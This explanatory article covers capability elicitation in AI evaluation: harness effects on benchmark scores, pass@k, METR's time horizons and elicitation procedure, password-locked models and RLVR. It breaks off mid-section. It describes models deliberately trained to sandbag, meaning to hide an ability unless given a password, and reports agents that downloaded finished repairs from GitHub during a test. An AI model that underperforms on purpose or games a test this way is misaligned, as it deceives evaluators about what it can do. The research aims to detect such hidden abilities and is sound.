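# Capability elicitation and uneven capability profiles in AI evaluation

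## What a capability test measures

Capability elicitation is the work that developers and evaluators do after an AI model's main training to bring out its best performance on a task. They may reword the instructions, give the model tools, let it try several times or train it a little further. Without this work, a test can badly understate what a model can do. The gains vary widely by task and are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, so a model can test as far stronger at one kind of work than another. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing which elicitation methods were used and what kind of task was tested.

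A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has had no special training in answering questions or following instructions. Later training, called post-training, teaches the model to do both, and often to write out long reasoning before it answers.

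An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, issuing a command, receiving the result and deciding what to do next. The software that runs this loop is the scaffold, or harness. It composes the opening instructions, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, shortens the record when it outgrows the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) and ends the attempt. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Inference is running a model after training, and the inference budget is the number of tokens, or the amount of money or time, that the model may use on one attempt. Budgets matter more than they used to because developers now widely use extra computing during inference, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review.

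### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias, which makes its allocations worse than its skill allows. Likewise, a system with excellent communication skills may do badly at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate.

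The two also behave differently in the mathematics of testing. In item response theory, the branch of psychological measurement on which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build, a test-taker has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty b, and the chance of success is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ, the logistic function, is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Here it passes 0.5 where ability equals difficulty, and the number a sets how steep the climb is. More ability never lowers the chance of success. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

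P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

In this formula, θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the task goes well, and A scales the peak to 1. One of their examples is a system that prefers red and must choose the pot with more money, a task that takes only trivial arithmetic. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red produces the wrong answer. If the blue pot holds $200, a much stronger preference does no harm.

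Most capability tests also partly measure propensity. A model that refuses a task or submits its work too early gets the same zero as a model that could not have done the task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. A test observes only performance. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, tries to narrow the gap by avoiding tasks where the result depends heavily on tooling or on the model's "disposition". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also distinguishes propensities from capabilities and has developers examine both as sources of risk.

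### One coding task in two configurations

When evaluators test an agent, they test a model and a harness working together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contains an invented coding task that can illustrate this. A program lets people log in with an empty password. The agent has to fix the code, and two automatic tests check that the program now rejects empty and missing passwords.

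Suppose Qwen3.8-27B attempts the task in two of the harnesses compared in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026). The first, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and keeps the full history of the attempt, which stops if the history outgrows the context window. The second, OpenCode, puts long instructions before the task, provides separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and condenses the history as it grows. In both harnesses, the model finds the login code and starts to write a correction. Suppose one of its responses then hits the output cap, the most tokens it may write in one response. OpenCode does not continue a response that the cap has cut off, so the correction may never reach the file. If it doesn't, the tests fail and the attempt counts as a failure, even though the model was halfway through the right repair.

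Something like this probably happened many times in the real experiment. Liu and Han used SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real problem reports from twelve Python software projects, each with hidden pass-or-fail tests. A solution passes only if it fixes the reported problem and breaks nothing else. Liu and Han use "configuration" to mean one model in one harness, run on one set of tasks with fixed settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed in nine configurations, excluding the 45 hardest tasks. Where there are two figures, the second is from a rerun with nothing changed. The column for Claude Opus 5.5 covers the 391 tasks that it completed in all three harnesses.

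| Harness | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

Qwen scores eight to nine points lower in OpenCode, and this gap coincides with responses being cut off at the cap. The other two models show nothing comparable. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash even scores 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

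Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, it often matters more than the choice of model. On SWE-bench Pro, the scores of six leading models differed by at most 4.9 points in one standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.9% to 55.4% when the harness changed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists a similar gap for an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, which scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its vendor's scaffold, but cautions that the settings behind such figures do not always match.

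Much of this evidence rests on a single run per harness, and single runs are noisy. In Liu and Han's data for the hardest tasks, rerunning the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did changing the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and attributed 2.7% of the variance in outcomes to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues say that a larger share for the model than for the scaffold would refute their claim, but only among models of comparable strength, and it is debatable whether these three are. There is still evidence that particular pairings of model and harness affect scores. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the nanobot harness trailed the best of seven harnesses by 10.3 points with one model and by 2.1 with another. A developer's own harness is also not always the best one for its model. In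 *SWE-Serve* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code and 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, although that gap amounts to only about three of the 53 tasks.

Changing the scaffold can change how many tokens a model uses even when its score stays about the same. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, at nearly the same accuracy. Under a tight inference budget, a difference like that could well change the score.

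The result also depends on the test conditions. When Liu and Han first ran their agents with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the finished repair from GitHub, which hosts the projects, in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access. The scoring rule also affects the result. Besides the two tests, Anthropic's login task has other checks, including a rubric for code quality and a check that the security log recorded the blocked attempt. If every check has to succeed, a patch that passes both tests can still fail.

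The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, asks testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to record the model version, provider, prompts, inference settings and scoring rules along with the result. It also notes that identical prompts make for a clean comparison, but that a prompt poorly suited to one model reveals little about what that model can do. In January 2026, the American standards body NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its notice on draft guidance, that consistent practice in this field was only beginning to emerge.

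### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a given problem succeeds. An attempt fails with chance 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

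If an agent has a 0.75 chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, called pass@3, is about 98%. Anthropic also describes a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For the same agent and three attempts, it is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k suits a setting where one good answer is enough and somebody can recognise it, while pass^k suits a service that customers expect to work every time.

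Pass@k rises quickly with k even when a model has only a small chance of solving a problem on each attempt. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average has a pass@100 of about 63% on it, but if the model has no chance of solving the problem, pass@k is zero for any k.

The formula applies to a single problem. For a whole benchmark, pass@k must be computed for each problem and then averaged, because it can't be derived from the average pass rate alone. For example, two models can each score 50% on a benchmark of two problems but differ in pass@10. If one always solves the first problem and never the second, its pass@10 is still 50%. If the other solves each problem half the time, its pass@10 is 99.9%.

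### The time horizon

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are, which makes rates from different benchmarks difficult to compare. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a METR paper, proposed a scale in familiar units of time. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the agent completes in 50% of attempts.

Kwa and colleagues first worked out how long people take to do 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. For most of the longer tasks, the researchers timed professionals with about five years'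 experience on average and offered them bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful human times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean is. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves, and they simply set the length of one small group of research tasks at eight hours.

Then the agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each. Some tasks yield a graded score, such as how far a program's speed improved, and for these the researchers set a threshold at the level of human performance and count everything below it as failure. That leaves, for each agent, a list of successes and failures on tasks of known length, to which they fit the curve

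P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

This is the logistic function of item response theory, with the logarithm of the human time t in place of difficulty. Each model has two fitted parameters, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts an 80% chance of success. With natural logarithms, that length is h divided by 4^(1/β). An agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's values in the 2025 paper were close to this, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Task lengths are measured by how long humans take to do the work, not how long the agent runs.

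A time horizon, like a pass rate, describes a model in a particular configuration. Kwa and colleagues gave most models the same basic scaffold, but they changed it for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview, which seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from their environment. With the basic scaffold, the same two models might have had shorter horizons.

A test score can understate what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that testers who skip elicitation may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get out of a model. Testers can also overestimate a model's capability, which METR notes will happen if they wrongly excuse real failures as accidents. Even an accurate score on one kind of task may not indicate how well a model does on another. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a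 news summary of the international review, lists mathematics and programming among the areas of greatest progress, but reports that the same general-purpose models can still fail at counting objects.

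## Latent capability and how it is elicited

A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines having a capability in two steps. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it does this under at least one reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, if the task is translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

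An evaluator will miss a capability if they don't know a prompt that elicits it. One successful prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability, but failures under many prompts can't rule it out, because somebody may still find a better one.

The definition leaves out abilities that appear only after further training. Evaluators who worry about misuse usually want to count those too, since anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can train it further. Elicitation in the wider sense therefore includes fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with better elicitation. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the best score a model could reach. If better elicitation raises the score, the gap was at least as large as the increase.

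### Methods of elicitation

Elicitation methods range from changing a few words of the input to retraining the model. AISI cites research that found gains from such methods comparable to increasing training compute five- to twentyfold.

Prompting changes only the model's input. An evaluator might ask the model to plan first or to split the task into parts. This takes a few extra tokens and some of the evaluator's time, and anyone with an ordinary account can do it. In 2022, researchers discovered chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, that discovery led to a second way of improving models, using extra computation at test time. Prompts can also make a model do worse. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues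 that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Worked examples are solved problems that the evaluator places in the prompt before the real one. They show the model what sort of answer to give without changing its weights. They are especially useful with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The examples take up room in the context window on every attempt, and somebody has to supply correct solutions.

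Tools and scaffolds change what a model can do with its output and what it sees next. A model with a command line, for instance, can run a calculation instead of guessing the result. Adding tools and scaffolds mainly takes engineering work and extra tokens. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that range from 23.2% in one scaffold to 38.8% in another, and finds that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well it works.

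Stronger models may need less help from their scaffolds. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), complex harnesses scored 9.6 and 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with models at the weak end of the range. The gains generally shrank as the models improved, though not steadily, perhaps because very weak models can't make use of a complex harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, only partly supports this trend. On one measure of success, better models' results varied much less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.73), but on a stricter measure, model quality and variation were barely related (+0.16).

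Models can also engineer their own harnesses. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write complete harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, use them to play five development games, and revise the code twice. Across 27 series of harness revisions, scores ranged from zero to near the maximum. Scores improved more on the five development games than on games the models had not used for revision.

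With repeated attempts, the evaluator has the model answer many times and keeps the best answer. This doesn't change the model, but k attempts take about k times as much compute as one. Picking the best answer is easy if a test suite can check it and much harder if the answer is an essay. The gain from extra attempts depends on the compute budget, so evaluators should report a curve of scores across budgets, not a single figure.

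In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects demonstrations, which are problems with good answers, and changes the model's weights to make those answers more probable. This requires access to the weights or to a developer's fine-tuning service. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that evaluators usually have to repeat fine-tuning for each dangerous task, whereas a developer can test many capabilities by prompting one "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests.

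Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model attempts problems, a verifier or human judge scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. This requires generating many attempts as well as training on them, and it works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Researchers disagree about whether large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly elicits abilities the model already has or adds new ones.

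### METR's procedure and its 2024 experiment

When a model fails a task, evaluators have to decide whether more elicitation would have helped. METR's 2024 guidelines sort the causes of failure by how easy they are to fix. A spurious bottleneck has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a bug fix, a better scaffold or a little training would remove it on practically any task. For example, the scaffold might have accidentally cut off the instructions, or the model might have refused on ethical grounds or submitted its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. A real bottleneck, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept or losing track of information from earlier in the attempt, has no obvious fix.

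METR also recognised that a fix that helps on one task may do harm on another. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

METR suggested distinguishing a spurious bad habit from a real weakness by asking whether an attentive person without expert knowledge could spot and correct it, and whether the errors mostly go in the same direction. A sentence in the prompt may well correct a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are, but no such sentence exists for a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates its token use.

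The procedure uses separate development and test sets of tasks. Evaluators first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available. They run it on the development set, identify the main causes of failure, fix what they can and run it again. They stop once they have dealt with all the major causes, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing. Then they run the model on the test set. They count real failures there, but may still remove spurious ones by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching the attempt and letting it continue, or counting the attempt as a success.

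Keeping the two sets apart stops evaluators from fitting the scaffold to the tasks that produce the final score. A development score much higher than the test score is a warning sign of overfitting, which Lehmann and Vahdati's models showed. METR also wanted a third party to be able to read the transcripts, since much depends on the evaluators' judgement. It described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested whether its types of failure behave as expected.

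METR tried to measure how much elicitation improves performance in an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now obsolete. It used 195 tasks in twelve families, such as building a simple web service, repairing a faulty server and estimating rough quantities, and allowed 500,000 tokens per task. In METR's simplest scaffold, with a worked example in the prompt, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded on 30%. METR then added a better prompt format, more tools and a reward model, which was a copy of the model trained on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions. At each step the agent generated eight possible actions and took the one the reward model rated highest. Together, these additions raised the score only to 38%, a gain that could have been due to chance.

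The gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR concluded that evaluators should train models to follow instructions and act as agents before testing them. It also tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to find after that training. Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

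METR gave reasons why the measured gains could be too large or too small. Its staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% was probably too low a starting point. They could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, so they may have missed larger gains from full access to the weights. The tentative conclusion about later gains has not held up well as a general rule, since Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger and thoroughly trained model, gained almost ten points on SWE-bench Pro from a change of harness.

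### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

An evaluator who tries several elicitation methods on an ordinary model can see which one scores highest, but not how much ability they all missed. Greenblatt and colleagues addressed this problem by hiding an ability of known size. They trained models to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker one otherwise. For programming, they used a DeepSeek model with about seven billion parameters and had it imitate Pythia-1B, which has about one billion. The locked model wrote good code only when the prompt contained the password. The researchers used its score with the password as a ceiling and measured how close each elicitation method came to it without the password.

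The four main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Where the model had to write a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries much less information than a whole solution. When explaining code mistakes, the model stayed well below the ceiling after fine-tuning on the reference answers, but came very close to it after fine-tuning on the strong model's own explanations.

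The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their full capability, however many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens tests such as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. It is also a problem for testing models that surpass human experts, since nobody could write good enough demonstrations for them.

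For reinforcement learning, the researchers mainly used expert iteration. The model answers 640 problems, a checker picks out the 64 best answers, the model trains on those, and the cycle repeats 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the model imitating Pythia-1B rarely reached a right answer and so had few to train on. When the researchers instead locked a model to produce random tokens, it gave no good answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

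These results may make natural hidden abilities look easier to recover than they are. A password lock is a simple rule, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers had also deliberately trained the strong behaviour into the model, so it may have been easier to elicit than an ability that no one had trained on purpose. They also usually added the lock by fine-tuning a finished model. In a toy experiment, they trained small models to apply chains of simple functions to four numbers and compared locks added afterwards with locks present from the start of training. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small.

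Researchers study deliberately altered models, called "model organisms", as stand-ins for models that sandbag, or underperform on purpose in a test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that both prompting and further training easily recover the abilities of password-locked models. A method's success on such a model may therefore be due more to a weak lock than to a strong method. The paper adds one training stage to make its models resist prompting and another to make them resist further training. A good lock must also leave the ability intact, since otherwise evaluators would be looking for an ability the model no longer has.

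*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a lock called circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. Prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the model's response and lets the model continue, still recovers part of the suppressed ability without demonstrations or training. So the optimistic results of 2024 hold for shallow locks, but it is still unclear how well they carry over to deeper ones.

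### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

When fine-tuning raises an ordinary model's score, the score alone doesn't show whether the training brought out an existing ability or added a new one. With a password-locked model, researchers know the ability was there before the fine-tuning.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell the two apart by how much information the model absorbs from its training data. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, its loss on that example is −log₂ p. This is also the number of bits it would take to send the answer to someone with a copy of the same model, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing to send. Excess description length (EDL) adds up the extra bits along the way:

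EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th training example just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose training raises the probability a model gives to right answers from 1/1024 (a loss of 10 bits) to 1/2 (a loss of 1 bit). If a single example causes the whole change, the EDL is 9 bits. If the loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 4,500 bits, even though the starting and final losses are the same as in the first case. If the training answers are random, the model learns nothing that helps with new examples, and the EDL is close to zero on average.

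A single example can have a large effect when the model only needs to find out what kind of answer is wanted. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which can be correctly answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of answer the task calls for, and the model can already do the arithmetic. *Bits That Count*, which measures EDL in several families of models, finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Donoway and colleagues also report that after they taught models a skill such as multiplication, a related task that had looked like teaching came to look like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Whether a given round of fine-tuning teaches or elicits therefore depends on what the model learned earlier.

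The amount of data is still an imperfect criterion. A short message can contain something entirely new, such as a door code the model has never seen. Learning an answer format also takes little data, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself. Their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning but not yet reinforcement learning.

The amount of compute is a worse criterion for separating elicitation from teaching, because an inefficient method can use a lot of compute without teaching anything. In Greenblatt and colleagues' programming experiments, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while expert iteration generated 32,000 answers over 50 rounds to achieve a similar result. The ability was equally latent in both cases. Very large training runs can teach new abilities, however, and Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish them from elicitation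 for that reason.

At least for prompts, it works better to ask whether the model or the prompt supplied the information. A dictionary in the prompt supplies the vocabulary that a translation test is meant to measure. For less obvious cases, a useful test from METR's guidelines is whether the same text would help on every task. If a model fails because it doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, the failure is spurious and evaluators can add a standard note to every prompt, but if it needed a hint about one particular problem, the failure is real. So "check your answer by running the code" elicits an ability, while a prompt that sets out the method for the problem at hand supplies part of one. If the model succeeds with that second prompt, the result shows that it can apply the method, but not that it would have found it.

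Fine-tuning on a few dozen solutions is harder to classify as elicitation or teaching, because solutions both show what is wanted and contain knowledge. Looking at which tasks improve helps to distinguish the two. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then trained it on demonstrations from only one of these subjects. Its performance on the other recovered as well. Solutions to programming problems don't contain the mathematics, so the model must already have had that ability. The same reasoning applies to the models that overtook Llama-7B after training on its answers. If a model improved only on problems very similar to those it had trained on, teaching would be the more natural explanation.

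A scaffold that manages a model's memory can greatly change the model's score, even if the scaffold contains no knowledge of the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example so far.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* presents turn-based puzzle games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions that takes compared with humans.

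ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer designed for its model. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, which is called compaction. The table gives the score and the run's cost, to the nearest hundred dollars, at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

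| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

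Astra's best score rose from 62.7% in the Standard harness to 99.9% in a different one, and the higher-scoring run cost less. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness. It notes that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter harness scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also objects to a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol was run in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

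In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the opposite case, based on GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in the then-official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, as in OpenAI's own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support it.

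The ARC Prize Foundation originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because, The Decoder reports, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who built the harness. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't know. Much of the knowledge in that harness had evidently come from its builders.

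That objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter harness, which contains nothing about any particular game and only gives the model back its own earlier reasoning. If the harness by itself produced the score, a weaker model with the same memory features should also come close to 100%, yet Sol reached only 38.3% with them. Sol played the public games and Astra a restricted set that ARC Prize considers easier, but ARC Prize expects scores on the two sets to be within 15 points of each other, so the choice of games is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60. More plausibly, Astra had the ability all along and the Standard harness kept much of it from showing.

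The 62.7% score is still useful because it measures how well Astra performs when it must decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and a shared harness makes it easier to compare different developers' models. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do for its users, because OpenAI's products also retain reasoning and use compaction.

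ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols' movements. This is also elicitation by the test of who supplied the information, because the programs came from the model and not from a person. However, the harness makes the comparison with people less fair, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

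## Whether reinforcement learning reveals abilities or adds them

When researchers fine-tune a password-locked model to bring out a hidden ability, they know the ability was already there because they hid it. Developers who train an ordinary model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) have no such knowledge of its existing abilities. RLVR produces large gains in mathematics and programming. If it only reveals existing abilities, evaluators could in principle learn what a trained model will be able to do by sampling its base model many times. If it adds new ones, tests run before the training could miss them completely.

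### How RLVR works

Training repeats a short cycle. The model writes several answers to a problem, say eight. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running a program's tests. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the i-th answer receives the "advantage"

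Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. The changed model then writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. A small constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problem then has no effect on the reward-driven part of the update.

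All eight answers fail 66% of the time if each has a 5% chance of being right, and 99% of the time if the chance is 0.1%. The model therefore learns little from the problems it is least likely to solve. It also uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps it solve one problem can make it worse at another.

### The argument that RLVR only reveals abilities

The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using pass@k with k up to 1,024. The trained models did better when k was small, but as k grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

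This could happen on a hypothetical benchmark of two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.05. After training, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model does better when both get five or more attempts. The base model will almost certainly solve the second problem at least once in 64 attempts, while the trained model will never solve it.

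Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. This view has spread among practitioners. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on training runs on one or a few processors, has a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

A crossover alone doesn't establish this conclusion, because a model that learns to solve one new problem but can no longer solve two old ones also falls behind at large k. Yue and colleagues therefore looked at which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a base model with seven billion parameters solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved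 20, and the base model had solved 19 of those. For two problems, they also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that they resembled the answers the base model tended to give.

They ran the same kind of comparison on a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This model scored well above its base model at every k, so pass@k curves can show when training has expanded a model's abilities.

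The losses at large k were less uniform than the conclusion suggests. In one experiment, 450 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 on held-out problems from 10.2% to 28.3% and lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. But in a comparison of six algorithms on the same problems, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model at pass@256, and on the easier benchmark MATH500, all six slightly exceeded it.

### Which crossovers are real

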